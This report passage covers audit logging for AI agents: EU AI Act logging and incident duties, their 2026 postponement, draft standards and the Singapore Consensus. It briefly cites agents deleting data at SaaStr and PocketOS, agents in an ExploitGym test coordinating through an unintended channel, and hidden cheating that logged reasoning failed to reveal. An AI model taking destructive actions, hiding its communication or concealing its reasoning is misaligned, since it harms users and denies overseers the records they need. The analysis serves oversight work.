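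The researchers call the scan a lower bound on the problem. That would require most of the findings to be real, but the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 (22%) in its highest confidence tier. The total also depends on how much code each project contains, so it does not mean that each project had about a hundred serious flaws.

The choice of projects also limits the result. MLAgentBench, a set of research tasks for testing agents, and Generative Agents, a simulation of the inhabitants of a small town, are not typical commercial products. A company that deploys an open-source agent can also attach its own recorder, which a scan of the original code would not find. The scan is therefore better evidence that developers of open-source agents neglect input checks than that deployed agents lack usable records.

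The 2024 AgentOps review covered 17 tools for observing agents and proposed a standard set of events for them to trace. According to Nian and colleagues, the review acknowledged that it may have missed links and interactions between steps, and it offered no way to assign responsibility or protect a record from changes. Developers have released many new tools since then, so the review describes an early stage of the field.

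Nian and colleagues also checked earlier research against their five requirements for an audit and found that no approach met all five. Only two provided any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. The papers covered subjects such as safety tests, guardrails and audit procedures, and many had no reason to propose a recorder. The comparison shows a gap in the literature, but the share of companies that could reconstruct an incident involving their own agents remains unknown.

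### What European law requires

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

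The act as adopted in 2024 also requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If an email agent were covered, its log would still exist when a customer complained three weeks later. An authority can ask the provider for access to the logs, but the act gives no similar right to an outside research group like METR.

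Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities. Brömme puts the general deadline at 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with special rules for some severe cases. The ExploitGym investigation shows that a company may still understand little about an incident by then. The investigators received the larger set of transcripts 26 days after OpenAI copied the message board, and those transcripts changed their view of how the agents had organized themselves. The act allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report and add to it later, which seems necessary for such incidents.

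These duties were due to start applying to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law that postponed them took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on July 8.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
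|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as employment, education and credit assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

As of December 2026, the logging requirement for high-risk systems does not yet apply. When it does, whether it covers an agent will depend on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but one that writes software or tells customers when their orders will arrive probably would not. In 2028, deletions like those at SaaStr and PocketOS could still happen without Article 12 having required anyone to keep a log.

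Other European laws may apply sooner, although they require incident reports rather than a general log of agent activity. Brömme discusses NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for essential and important organizations, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers manufacturers of digital products. Both require an early warning within 24 hours of certain incidents and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026. To meet such deadlines, a company needs records good enough to establish quickly when an incident began and what it affected.

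### Draft standards and the Singapore Consensus

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. An international draft, ISO/IEC (2025), sets out common requirements for AI logs and a model of the information they should contain. A separate European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also covers logging and went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft had reached its final draft stage, but neither standard was finished.

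The catalog entry for the European version of the international standard lists June 2027 as its publication date. That would leave companies about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognized European standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers, so the standard's wording could largely determine what counts as an adequate log in practice.

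The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends more than Article 12 requires, but it has no legal force. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included AI developers, academics and government safety institutes. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, which means that authorized parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterward. Under the guidance, the agent's developer should build the logging system and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them, while the company that deploys the agent should protect the log and make it tamper-evident.

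| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Automatic event logs, with a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification | Inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans |
| Integrity | Article 12 does not explicitly require tamper-evidence | Tamper-evidence and protection of the log |
| Outside access | Authorities can request logs from the provider | Access for "authorised parties", without naming an independent investigator |

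A log with the content the Consensus recommends would have helped explain the PocketOS deletion, because it would have included the plans the agent rejected and the information that influenced its decision. But the logged reasoning could still omit what led to the action, as it did in OpenAI's experiments with hidden cheating.

The guidance on groups of agents has a similar practical limit. It makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. That works for messages sent through that software, but the agents in the ExploitGym test communicated through a channel OpenAI had not intended them to use. To find such channels, a company would also have to monitor the shared services its agents can reach.

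Neither the act nor the Consensus would have given Crane a right to inspect Railway's records. A company in Crane's position would need a contract with its host that grants this right and covers the token's permissions and the state of the backups as well as the agent's commands.
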